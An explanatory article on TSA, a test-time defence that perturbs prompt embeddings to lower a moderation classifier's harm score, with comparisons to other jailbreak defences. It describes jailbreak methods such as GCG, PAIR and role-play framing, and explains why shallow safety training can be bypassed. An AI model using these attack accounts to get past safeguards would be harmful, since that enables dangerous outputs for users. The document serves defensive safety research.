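# Test-time optimisation for reducing harmful outputs from instruction-tuned language models

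## What is changed at test time, and how is harm scored?

Developers who release a large language model to the public usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, but that training fails on some prompts. They can train the model further, or they can use test-time optimisation, which works without changing the trained model. "Test time", or inference time, is when someone uses the finished model. For each prompt separately, the method adjusts the numbers that the model receives as input until a second program, which rates text for harmful content, gives the model's answer a low enough score.

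In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested this method, which they named TSA, on five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers, or weights). They developed it from TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings), which they had used in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) to reduce toxic language in models with no safety training.

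### The prompt as a matrix

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000 entries. The model then uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers learned during training. A prompt of T tokens becomes a matrix X with T rows, one per token, and d columns.

These matrices are large. Among the models in the TSA tests, d is 1,152 for Google's Gemma 3 1B, 4,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 5,120 for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The median prompt in HarmBench, a set of 400 plainly worded harmful requests, has 17 tokens, so its matrix for Llama contains 17 × 4,096, or about 70,000, numbers. WildJailbreak, the other benchmark, puts its harmful requests inside role-play and invented scenarios. Its median harmful prompt has 126 tokens, which makes over half a million numbers for Llama.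 The chat template adds more rows, for the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token given X, draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The finished text is a completion. The same X can give different completions because each draw involves chance.

A row of X doesn't have to match an entry in the vocabulary, because this arithmetic works on any vector. The vocabulary's hundred thousand points leave a space of several thousand dimensions almost empty. Shifting the row for "car" slightly, to a position that belongs to no token, somewhat changes the probabilities the model computes, although the prompt still reads "car". TSA and TIDE both look for useful shifts of this kind by changing X at random and checking the score.

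### Changing the weights or changing the input

The usual way to make a model safer is to change its weights. This requires access to the weights, training data and hardware for a training run, and Saglam and Kalogerias point out that developers may have to retrain whenever the model or the safety target changes. But once the model is trained, the change applies to every later prompt with no extra computation at test time.

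A change to X applies to only one prompt, so the method has to start again for the next. The method needs no training data and no derivatives computed through the model. It needs only the ability to feed the model an altered embedding matrix, a function that scores the resulting text, and enough computing time to run the model repeatedly.

Saglam and Kalogerias describe this as treating the model as a black box. The phrase is fair because TSA never inspects the model's internal layers, but it can mislead because commercial services typically accept and return only text, so their customers cannot submit a matrix. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that the method works on any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, but not on a model that outsiders can reach only through a text interface. The company that runs such a service could still apply the method itself.

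### Why safety-trained models refuse or comply

A language model is first trained on huge quantities of web text, and at this stage it only continues the text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on judgements about which of its responses are better, using reinforcement learning from human feedback or a simpler procedure called direct preference optimisation. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline certain requests.

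Until recently, safety training taught models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright, depending on which side of a boundary it fell. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the models in ChatGPT this way. The company's written policy on illicit behaviour made the same two-way division.

The split also has a mechanical cause. Refusals begin with stock phrases, and the beginning of an answer largely determines the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". That version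 had already learned from ordinary prose that text that begins by declining seldom goes on to comply. The two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of the answer, which suggests that safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and safety alignment does not have to be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation at positions 20 to 100 of a response, well past the opening phrase.

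Response counts mostly fit the two-way pattern. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts each. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In nearly all the rest, they refused or otherwise did not provide what the prompt asked for. Intermediate responses were also rare for prompts that merely look dangerous. An unmodified model tested in *UpSafe°C* (2025) complied fully with 71.57% of these prompts, refused 26.23% and gave an intermediate response to 2.20%.

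Partial answers are more common in other tests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B, also one of the TSA models, on 876 harmful prompts with 20 sampling settings each. The model refused 83.1% of the time, complied 5.9% of the time and gave limited information with caveats the remaining 10.9% of the time. The verdict was the same in all 20 runs for 68% of the prompts. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, perhaps because it is debatable whether reproducing a song lyric counts as harm. Partial answers are even more common for biology questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. One group of frontier models in *RefusalBench* (2026) partially complied with a median of 19.1% of these questions. Some of this variation comes from how each study defined "partial", so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

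Developers have also begun to train models deliberately to give responses between refusal and full compliance. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced the refusal boundary with a reward that multiplies a safety rating of the answer by a helpfulness rating, so the model can earn reward for a general answer that omits the dangerous details. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research that moves from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. "Refuse or comply" is therefore a good approximation for many instruction-tuned models on openly harmful prompts, but it is less accurate for newer models and ambiguous requests.

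Saglam and Kalogerias gave two-state output as a reason to doubt that TIDE's approach would carry over. A model without safety training can change its continuation gradually as the input changes. If the output has two states, small changes to X may have no effect until the response flips from one state to the other.

### Toxicity and harm

TIDE and TSA also differ in what they are meant to reduce. TIDE is meant to reduce toxicity, which here means overtly offensive language such as insults, slurs and profanity. Saglam and Kalogerias measured it by scoring 20-token continuations with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit.

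A text can be harmful without toxic language. For example, a toxicity scorer would probably give a low score to polite instructions for forging a prescription. A man's curses at his broken lawnmower are toxic by the usual measures but endanger nobody. TSA needed a different scorer because the harm relevant to it lies in what a response describes, encourages or enables.

### The moderation classifier

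That scorer is the OpenAI Moderation API, a free service that rates the text a program sends it. OpenAI intends it for developers who want to filter content, route it to a human reviewer or act against an account. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the same 13 categories as the company's current guide, and they fall into six families.

| Family | Categories | Content covered |
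|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment; harassment/threatening | Harassing language towards any target; the same with violence or serious harm |
| Hate | hate; hate/threatening | Hatred on grounds such as race, religion, gender or disability; the same with violence or serious harm |
| Illicit | illicit; illicit/violent | Advice or instructions for illicit acts; the same with references to violence or to getting a weapon |
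| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Promotion or depiction of self-harm; a speaker's own intention; encouragement or instructions |
| Sexual | sexual; sexual/minors | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services; sexual content involving anyone under 18 |
| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Death, violence or injury; the same in graphic detail |

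The harassment and hate categories overlap with toxicity. The illicit and self-harm/instructions categories cover polite but dangerous text that a profanity scorer would not flag.

Saglam and Kalogerias say there are 13 categories but list only 12, omitting plain "self-harm". This is probably a writing error, since OpenAI's technical reference shows a separate score for that category in every reply, and a program that takes the highest score returned would include it automatically.

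For each category, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. OpenAI defines the score as the classifier's confidence that the text contains content of that kind. The score does not measure severity. A text that scores 0.9 for "violence" very probably depicts violence, but that could be a bar fight or a massacre. If any category is flagged, the text as a whole counts as flagged.

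OpenAI does not publish the score thresholds for its flags, which may differ between categories. It also plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that developers may have to recalibrate rules based on the scores. Repeating the TSA experiments later may therefore produce different scores for identical text.

### From thirteen scores to one

An optimisation needs a single number to push down. TSA uses the highest of the category scores, so the harm score of a response y is

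h(y) = max s_c(y), taken over all categories c,

where s_c(y) is the score in category c. An invented example shows what this choice does. Suppose that someone asks how to get into a locked car that is not theirs, and that a model might respond in any of three ways.

| Category | Instructions for opening the car | A story in which the owner beats up a thief | A refusal that suggests calling the owner |
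|---|---|---|---|
| illicit | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| illicit/violent | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| violence | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| each of the other ten | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Harm score (highest)** | **0.62** | **0.31** | **0.03** |
| Average of all 13 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An average would give the instructions nearly the same score as the refusal, because twelve low scores would dilute the high one. Using the maximum also keeps the method from exchanging one kind of harm for another. The story has a low "illicit" score, but it still gets 0.31 for its violence. We can't tell from the table whether the service would flag either of the first two responses, because that depends on the unpublished thresholds.

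TSA calculates harm from the response alone. A harmful request does no damage through the model if the model refuses it, and an innocuous-looking request can produce a dangerous response, so scoring the prompt would miss what the method is meant to control. A user's intent is also hard to infer from a prompt. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. Because TSA scores the output, it can treat every prompt the same way without having to infer the user's intent.

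The harm score measures what is in the response, not whether the model complied with the request. A refusal that repeats the harmful request can therefore score high, as Saglam and Kalogerias note, and OpenAI warns that refusals can trigger flags for the same reason. OpenAI's example of "illicit" content is just the phrase "how to shoplift", which a model might quote while declining to explain.

### The stopping threshold

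TSA first generates a response from the unaltered X and scores it. If the harm score is below 0.1, TSA stops and leaves the embeddings unchanged. This is the common case, since the median score without any defence was below 0.1 for every model and benchmark in the main results. If the score is 0.1 or higher, TSA alters X, generates a new response and scores it, repeating until the score falls below 0.1 or it has completed ten rounds. In the car example, TSA would stop immediately if the first response were the refusal and continue if it were either of the other two.

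Saglam and Kalogerias took the figure of 0.1 from developers' practice. It is a rule for when to stop work and has no known relation to OpenAI's flags. It is numerically stricter than TIDE's threshold of 0.5, but the two scales measure different things. Perspective's developers calibrate its score as a probability, so a text scoring above 0.5 is more likely toxic than not.

TSA stops optimising a response once its score falls below the threshold of 0.1. It accepts a response that scores 0.099, for example, even if another step would easily lower the score to 0.01. This protects ordinary answers from needless changes. It also means that many scores after optimisation are below 0.1 simply because the procedure keeps running until they are.

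## How does optimising a prompt's embeddings lower its harm score?

If the first response to a prompt scores 0.1 or more, TSA looks for a nearby matrix X from which the model gives a less harmful response. It adds random noise to X, compares the resulting harm scores and moves X in the direction that appears to lower them. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. TSA can't calculate derivatives because the model chooses its words partly at random and the moderation classifier, which runs on OpenAI's servers, returns only scores and flags.

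### The procedure

Saglam and Kalogerias set out TSA as a loop. It starts from the prompt's original matrix, X₀, and runs for up to ten rounds. In each round:

1. The model generates a response from the current matrix, and the moderation classifier scores it.
2. If the score is the lowest so far, TSA stores the matrix.
3. If the score is below 0.1, TSA stops.
4. Otherwise, TSA makes N = 8 noisy copies of the matrix, called probes here, by adding a fresh random amount to every number. The model responds to each probe, and the classifier scores the eight responses.
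5. From the nine scores, TSA estimates the direction in which the harm score rises fastest.
6. TSA rescales this direction to length 1 and moves the matrix a fixed distance, the step size, in the opposite direction.
7. If the cosine similarity between the new matrix and X₀ is below 0.2, TSA pulls the matrix back to that limit.

At the end, TSA returns the stored matrix, the best one it has scored. The length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two matrices and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

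A full round takes nine responses. A prompt that the first step fixes therefore takes ten, and a prompt that never falls below the threshold takes 90 over ten rounds. The last eight are wasted because the loop ends before the model responds to the matrix from the tenth round.

TSA uses the probes only to choose a direction. Even if a probe yields a harmless response, TSA discards that probe and moves to a new matrix, whose response may be more harmful.

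Because of the rescaling, the size of the score differences does not affect how far the matrix moves. Differences of 0.001 produce as long a step as differences of 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias chose this so that one step size would suit every prompt. If all nine scores are identical, the estimate is zero, so it has no direction and cannot be rescaled. The pseudocode has no rule for this case.

The cosine limit is meant to keep the matrix out of regions the model wasn't trained on, but 0.2 is a loose limit. It corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the matrix has to move by at least 98% of its original length to reach it.

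TIDE applies the same estimate, rescaling and cosine limit to its toxicity scores, with a threshold of 0.5. In Saglam and Kalogerias's pseudocode, however, TIDE updates the matrix before checking the score, so even a prompt with a harmless continuation gets one step. TIDE also returns the last matrix instead of the best, so a bad final step can undo earlier progress. TSA checks the score before the first update and returns the best matrix.

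### The estimate, with a worked example

Write Φ(X) for the harm score of the model's response to X. The estimated direction is

g = (1/N) × the sum over all probes i of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a matrix of the same shape as X, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale μ sets the size of the random changes. The formula weights each noise matrix by how much it changed the score, then averages the results.

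Here is one update with invented numbers. The prompt has two tokens with two numbers each, there are two probes, μ is 0.1 and the step size is 0.5.

| | First token | Second token | Harm score | Change in score ÷ μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current matrix X | (1.0, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.60 | |
| Probe with noise U₁ | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 0.70 | +1 |
| Probe with noise U₂ | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.40 | −2 |

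For the probes, the token columns show the noise before TSA multiplies it by μ. The estimate is half of (1 × U₁ − 2 × U₂), which is (−1.5, −1.5) for the first token and (1, 1) for the second. Its length is about 2.55, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (−0.59, −0.59) and (0.39, 0.39). TSA multiplies this by 0.5 and subtracts it from X, which gives the new matrix (1.29, 0.79) and (−0.60, 0.60). Its cosine similarity with the original is 0.97, well above the limit. The matrix has moved towards U₂, which lowered the score, and away from U₁, which raised it. TSA would now generate a response from the new matrix and score the response.

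### Where the formula comes from

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input number, and it points in the direction of steepest rise. A harm score may not have slopes, since a small change to X can leave the response unchanged or replace it with a quite different one. TSA avoids this problem by using a result from Nesterov and Spokoiny's *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017). Random search is much older, according to the survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), but Nesterov and Spokoiny worked out how well it performs.

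They replace the score with a smoothed version, the average score over all noisy copies of X:

Φ_μ(X) = E[Φ(X + μU)]

Here E means the average over the random matrix U. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, the discussion paper that preceded the article, finds the gradient of this average by a change of variable. Let Y = X + μU be the noisy copy. The average is then an integral over every possible Y:

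Φ_μ(X) = C × ∫ Φ(Y) exp(−‖Y − X‖² / 2μ²) dY

C is a constant, and ‖Y − X‖ is the distance between the two matrices. X now appears only inside the bell curve, so we can differentiate with respect to X without ever differentiating Φ. This multiplies the expression under the integral by (Y − X)/μ², which equals U/μ. Turning the integral back into an average gives

∇Φ_μ(X) = E[Φ(X + μU) × U] / μ

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The entries of U average zero, so Φ(X) × U averages zero too, and we can subtract it without changing the result:

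∇Φ_μ(X) = E[(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) × U] / μ

TSA cannot average over infinitely many noise matrices, so it averages over eight.

The subtraction does not change the full average, but it matters a great deal with few probes. Without it, the estimate can become arbitrarily large as μ shrinks, according to *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024). In the worked example, the weights would be 0.70/0.1 = 7 and 0.40/0.1 = 4. Both are positive, so TSA would move away from both noise matrices, including the one that lowered the score.

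More probes make the estimate less erratic, because its variance falls in proportion to 1/N. A large noise scale μ averages the score over a wide area, so the result may be a poor guide to the area near X. Reducing μ keeps the probes close to X, but the formula then divides by a small number, which magnifies any random variation in the scores.

### Which assumptions fail

The theory needs two further assumptions to connect the smoothed score with the harm score itself. The first is that the harm score is Lipschitz-continuous, which means its slope never exceeds some fixed number L. With n = T × d numbers in the matrix, the smoothed score then differs from the harm score by at most μL√n. The second is that the harm score's slopes change gradually, which keeps the gradient of the smoothed score close to that of the harm score.

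Taking the maximum over categories can break the second assumption. If a response's "illicit" score is falling while its "violence" score is rising, the slope of the maximum changes abruptly where the two scores cross. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that their bound on the gradient therefore does not apply as stated, but they report that in their experiments the same category stayed highest throughout the optimisation of each prompt, so in practice TSA was following a single score. They could also have replaced the maximum with a smooth weighted average, but did not.

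Nesterov also proved that this kind of search approaches a flat point of the smoothed function even when the original has kinks and many separate valleys. But the proof's bound on the number of search steps grows with the cube of n, which is in the hundreds of thousands here.

Sampled text causes a more basic problem, because a response is a string of tokens and can't change gradually. If the model always chose the most likely next token, a tiny change to X would usually leave the response the same, but at some points it would flip a token and make the score jump, and no finite L can bound a jump. If the model draws its tokens at random, Φ(X) can differ between runs with the same X.

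The expected score does change smoothly. It is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability multiplied by its harm score. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind these models, the probabilities vary smoothly with X, while the score of any given text stays fixed. The maximum over categories is then no longer a difficulty, because the classifier computes it on finished text.

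Saglam and Kalogerias ran their TIDE experiments at temperature 1.0 and averaged the scores of eight completions for every matrix, so each round took 72 completions. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. For TSA, they set the temperature to 0.1, so that the model nearly always picks its most likely token, and scored one response per matrix.

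Some randomness remains even at 0.1. Nesterov's version for random functions uses the same random draw at both points it compares, which cancels much of the random variation. TSA's pseudocode doesn't pair the draws this way. With a noise scale of 0.1, the formula multiplies the remaining variation by ten.

The formula for the smoothed gradient still holds, because its derivation never differentiates Φ and a score between 0 and 1 always has an average, even if it is discontinuous. The connection between the smoothed score and the score at X is less certain.

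For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful WildJailbreak prompts average about 142 tokens, so n is 142 × 4,096 = 581,632, not counting the chat template. With μ = 0.1, the bound on the difference between the two scores is about 76 × L. If a step of length 1.3, the setting for this model, lowers the score by 0.5, then L must be at least 0.38. The bound is then at least about 29, which is uninformative because both scores lie between 0 and 1. Saglam and Kalogerias say that nobody can check the assumptions by querying a black box, and that they offer the bounds only as motivation.

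### Why the prompt still reads the same

One can turn an altered matrix back into text by replacing each row with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. Saglam and Kalogerias did this for their optimised matrices and recovered the original prompt exactly in every case, as had happened with TIDE. They call the change "sub-lexical" because it takes place below the level of tokens.

In their explanation, each token has a cell around it containing all the points closer to it than to any other token. Because the vocabulary fills so little of the embedding space, these cells are large compared with TSA's steps, so each prompt embedding stays in its original token's cell. The shift still changes next-token probabilities, sometimes enough to replace an answer with a refusal.

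The arithmetic for Llama supports this explanation. A step of length 1.3 over 142 rows moves each row by about 0.11. To cross into another token's cell, a row has to move more than halfway towards that token, measured along the line between them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given line. A step therefore moves a row only about 0.002 towards or away from any particular token.

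Moving the embeddings this far in almost any direction, useful or not, would leave the tokens unchanged. The recovered text shows that the steps were small relative to the gaps between tokens, but it is not evidence that the direction was a good one. TSA also works only when the model responds differently to the optimised embeddings, so identical text does not mean that the model processes the request identically.

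### How accurate is the direction?

With eight probes, TSA's gradient estimate points in a direction almost unrelated to the true gradient, at least for prompts of realistic length. Saglam and Kalogerias describe TSA as gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving against the gradient, but that description would be accurate only with more probes.

To see why, take the case that suits the method best. Suppose that the harm score changes linearly with X, so that the gradient is the same everywhere, and that sampling adds no noise. Each probe then measures exactly how steep the score is in one random direction. For the average WildJailbreak prompt on Llama, this means eight measurements in a space of 581,632 dimensions. The estimate is a mixture of the eight noise matrices, and its expected cosine similarity with the true gradient is about

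√(N/n) = √(8/581,632) ≈ 0.004

The estimate is therefore almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with an angle about 0.2 degrees short of 90. A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1 with it. If TSA moves 1.3 along its estimate, it moves only about 0.005 along the gradient.

A better formula could not estimate the gradient much more accurately from the same eight probes. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that the best possible estimate is the projection of the true gradient onto the space spanned by the probed directions. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so TSA's estimate is already very close to the best one. A curved score surface would not help either, because the limit applies to any combination of eight random matrices.

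Accuracy on this scale takes far more probes. With TSA's formula, reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 194,000. Measuring the slope for each number separately takes one more query than there are numbers, according to *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020), which here means 581,633 responses for a single step.

In theory, a random search makes up for poor directions by taking many steps. Nesterov proved that on convex functions, which have a single valley, it usually needs at most n times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent, where n is the number of variables. When he tested this on a smooth function, the random search needed about 4n steps for every step of gradient descent, which he attributed to a cautious step size. TSA takes at most ten steps, and with Llama it usually stops after one.

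The probes are also much longer than the steps. A noise matrix with 581,632 entries has a length of about 763, so a probe with μ = 0.1 lies about 76 away from X. The method estimates the slope at X from eight such probes, then takes a step of 1.3, which is 59 times shorter than a probe.

Given these figures, the linear picture can't be right for Llama. If the score were linear, a typical probe would change it by 0.1 times the slope, and a step would lower it by about 0.005 times the slope, a twentieth as much. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a probe can't change the score by more than 1, and a step should rarely lower it by more than about 0.05. Yet Saglam and Kalogerias report that a single step typically takes Llama's score far below the threshold, so something other than a steady descent along the gradient must produce such large falls.

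The same calculation for all five models uses Saglam and Kalogerias' settings and, for simplicity, 142 tokens throughout.

| Model | Numbers per token (d) | Noise scale μ | Step size | Probe length ÷ step length | Expected cosine | Fall from a step ÷ typical change from a probe (linear case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 17 | 0.003 | 0.17 |
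| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 59 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 3,072 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 13 | 0.004 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.075 | 1.75 | 17 | 0.007 | 0.16 |

The estimated direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient for every model. The argument based on how far the score falls is strongest for Llama and much weaker for GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, the probes are only about four times as long as the steps, so a linear score could in principle fall a long way in one step.

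TIDE has a milder form of the same problem because its prompts are shorter. For Llama, it used 16 probes, a noise scale of 0.03 and a step size of 0.3. For a ten-token prompt, the expected cosine would be about 0.02.

### Would a random step do as well?

Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that eight probes are few for so many dimensions, but argue that the direction does not have to be precise. They think the Llama prompts that enter the loop typically lie close to a broad region of matrices that produce safe responses, and that "even a crude descent direction suffices" to reach it. They cite an earlier study, with Saglam as first author, which found that a model's internal representations of harmful and benign prompts lie very close together once the prompts have adversarial framing. They also infer that the harm score falls steeply near the edge of the safe region, which would explain why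 one short step can lower it so much.

Saglam and Kalogerias's sensitivity tests fit this account. They ran Llama and Gemma on the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, varying N from 1 to 32 and the noise scale from 0.005 to 0.15. Llama's mean score hardly changed with either setting. Over that range of noise scales, the length of a probe grows from about 3 times that of a step to about 88 times. If success depended on measuring the local slope, such a large change should affect the score. Their search for good settings also fits this account. For each model, they tried 24 to 35 combinations of noise scale and step size on 75 prompts, and most of those with large steps performed about equally well.

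Saglam and Kalogerias report that TSA can lower the harm score even with a single probe (N = 1). In that case, the estimate is just the probe's noise matrix multiplied by a positive or negative number. After rescaling, TSA moves the embeddings a distance of 1.3 towards the probe if its response scored lower than the current one, and 1.3 away from it if the response scored higher. The direction is therefore random except for its sign, which depends on one comparison.

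They also tried reversing the steps to make responses more harmful, but this did not produce meaningfully harmful outputs. They explain that most unaltered responses already have low scores, so the differences between probes are mostly noise, and that, because of safety training, the matrices near these prompts also lead to refusals. This again suggests that small displacements in any direction tend to produce safe responses. But because the starting scores were so low, the experiment does not show whether direction matters for a prompt whose original response is harmful.

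Gemma gives mixed evidence on whether the accuracy of the estimated direction matters. It has the shortest embeddings of the five models, so its estimates should be the most accurate, yet TSA worked least well on it. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its safety training may be too thin, or its embedding space too small, for TSA to reach a safe matrix. Either would mean that having safe embeddings near the prompt matters more than having an accurate direction. But Gemma was also more sensitive to the settings than Llama was, and Saglam and Kalogerias say that a larger N, meaning more probes, "helps slightly". Since TSA never returns a probe, extra probes can only help by improving the direction. A slight gain without error bars is weak evidence, but a more accurate direction may help somewhat when the safe region is harder to reach.

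Saglam and Kalogerias proposed that detoxification does not need an exact direction, and the numbers fit this more modest hypothesis much better than their claim, in the same discussion, that TIDE is a "near-optimal" way of steering a model through its embeddings. They based that claim on the direction coming from the toxicity score itself, but it also requires the estimate to be close to the gradient, which it isn't with 8 or 16 probes.

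A control experiment could show whether the estimated direction helps lower the scores, but Saglam and Kalogerias do not report one. It would run the TSA loop with the same stopping threshold, ten-round limit and step size, but move the matrix in a random direction each round. If the scores fell just as far, the estimated direction would be contributing nothing. A second control with no step would show how much of the fall comes from generating another response and keeping the best, since responses can vary even at temperature 0.1.

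The tests include RESTA, a defence that adds undirected noise to the embeddings. It can't serve as this control because, at its noise scale of 0.08, each displacement is about 47 times as long as TSA's step on Llama, and because it combines ten noisy copies by majority vote.

The probes account for eight of the nine responses in every full round. If random steps worked equally well, TSA could drop the probes and would need only one response per round.

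## How else can a prompt or a response be adjusted at test time?

TSA starts a new search for each prompt whose first response scores too high. Many other defences that don't change the model's weights do any optimising in advance and then treat every prompt the same way. They also act at different points, from the wording of the prompt to the finished response.

Researchers usually judge these defences by attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get the model to comply. Each study has its own test for compliance, so rates from different studies are not comparable. The results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest because they concern models that are now several generations old.

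### Adding a fixed prompt

The simplest defence is a handwritten reminder to behave responsibly, which the developer adds to every user's message. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduces RPO, a method that searches automatically for a more effective text. The resulting suffix makes the model likely to refuse even when the user submits a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past safety training.

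The search uses two losses, each equal to −log p(target answer). The adversarial loss is low when the model is likely to comply, and the safe loss is low when it is likely to refuse. RPO searches for the suffix that gives the lowest safe loss on the most effective known jailbreak, which is the one with the lowest adversarial loss.

Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps, as TSA's embeddings can, so RPO replaces whole tokens. It uses the model's gradients to list promising replacements at each position, tries a random batch of them and keeps the best. At intervals, it checks which jailbreak works best against the current suffix and then optimises the suffix against that one.

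Zhou and colleagues report attack success rates of 0% on Llama-2 and 6% on GPT-4 with JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The GPT-4 result shows an advantage of using fixed text, which is that a developer can find the suffix on an open model and paste it into prompts for a closed one. Zhou and colleagues say their theory guarantees a lower attack success rate on the prompts and attacks used in the search, but the inequality they state only rules out a higher one.

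Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, used a similar token search to find a 15-token prefix. For 100 rounds, they alternately improved a 20-token attack and the prefix that had to resist it, using 25 harmful prompts. The prefix also had to preserve normal answers to ordinary questions, so it minimised

α × (loss on the normal answer) + (1 − α) × (loss on the refusal)

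where α sets the balance. Without the first term, a prefix that made the model refuse everything would do perfectly well.

Mo and colleagues tested the prefix against five attacks, including GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply. Average attack success fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues had warned that tuning a prompt only against GCG might limit its effect on other attacks. On Vicuna, however, the prefix also cut the success of PAIR, in which a second language model writes the jailbreaks, from 79% to 1%.

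In the same tests, a handwritten reminder gave Vicuna no protection, but it lowered Llama-2's average to 1.4%, almost as far as the optimised prefix did. Optimising the prefix therefore made a large difference only for Vicuna. Mo and colleagues consider protection against fully informed attackers too demanding a standard, so they assumed that attackers do not know the defence.

### Learning a fixed prompt as embeddings

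A soft prompt is a set of embedding rows that need not correspond to any words. DRO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a soft prompt that moves the model's internal representation of a request towards regions where the model tends to refuse. DRO learns this soft prompt in advance and adds it to every prompt, whereas TSA alters the embedding rows of the user's own prompt. When Mo and colleagues tested DRO against their five attacks, the attacks' average success rate was 10.0% on Vicuna and 1.0% on Llama-2.

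Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD) learns two opposing soft prompts. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 200 instructions from ChatGPT, half of them harmful, and had a model without safety training answer each one under three different system prompts, producing 600 instruction-response pairs. They then trained a "safeguarding" prompt to favour refusing the harmful instructions and an "adversarial" prompt to favour complying with them. They also trained both prompts to preserve normal answers to the safe instructions. Training takes a few minutes on a GPU for each model.

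At test time, the model processes the user's request once with each soft prompt. This gives two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. ACD combines them for every token:

combined logit = safeguarding logit − α × adversarial logit

Suppose the safeguarding prompt gives "Sure" a logit of 2.2 and "Sorry" a logit of 2.0, while the adversarial prompt gives them 4.0 and −1.0. With α at 0.5, the combined logits are 0.2 and 2.5. If these were the only two options, the probability of "Sorry" would rise from 45% to 91%. The subtraction penalises "Sure" because the adversarial prompt strongly favours it.

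Across seven models and five sets of harmful questions, Zhang and colleagues report that the average share of harmless responses rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4%. Contrasting that safety prompt with no system prompt, which requires no training, reached 85.4%. Most of the gain came from models with weak safety training. For a version of Llama 2 with no safety training, the share rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, whereas the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat already gave harmless responses at least 98% of the time on the three benchmarks they tried. Those benchmarks used plain harmful questions, which left a well-trained model almost no room to improve.

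### Making random changes and taking a vote

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the defence classifies each response as safe or unsafe and returns one that matches the majority. This is meant to work because changing a few characters disables an attack string like GCG's but leaves the harmful request readable enough for the model to refuse. RESTA takes the same approach but adds noise to embeddings instead of changing characters. Neither method uses a harm score to choose its changes.

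A vote amplifies whatever the noisy copies tend to do. If each of ten copies independently has an 80% chance of producing a refusal, the chance that at least six do is 97%. If each has only a 40% chance, that figure falls to 17%, so the vote does worse than a single noisy copy. This matters for jailbreaks that rely on a story or a false justification, because such a prompt usually means the same thing after a few typing errors.

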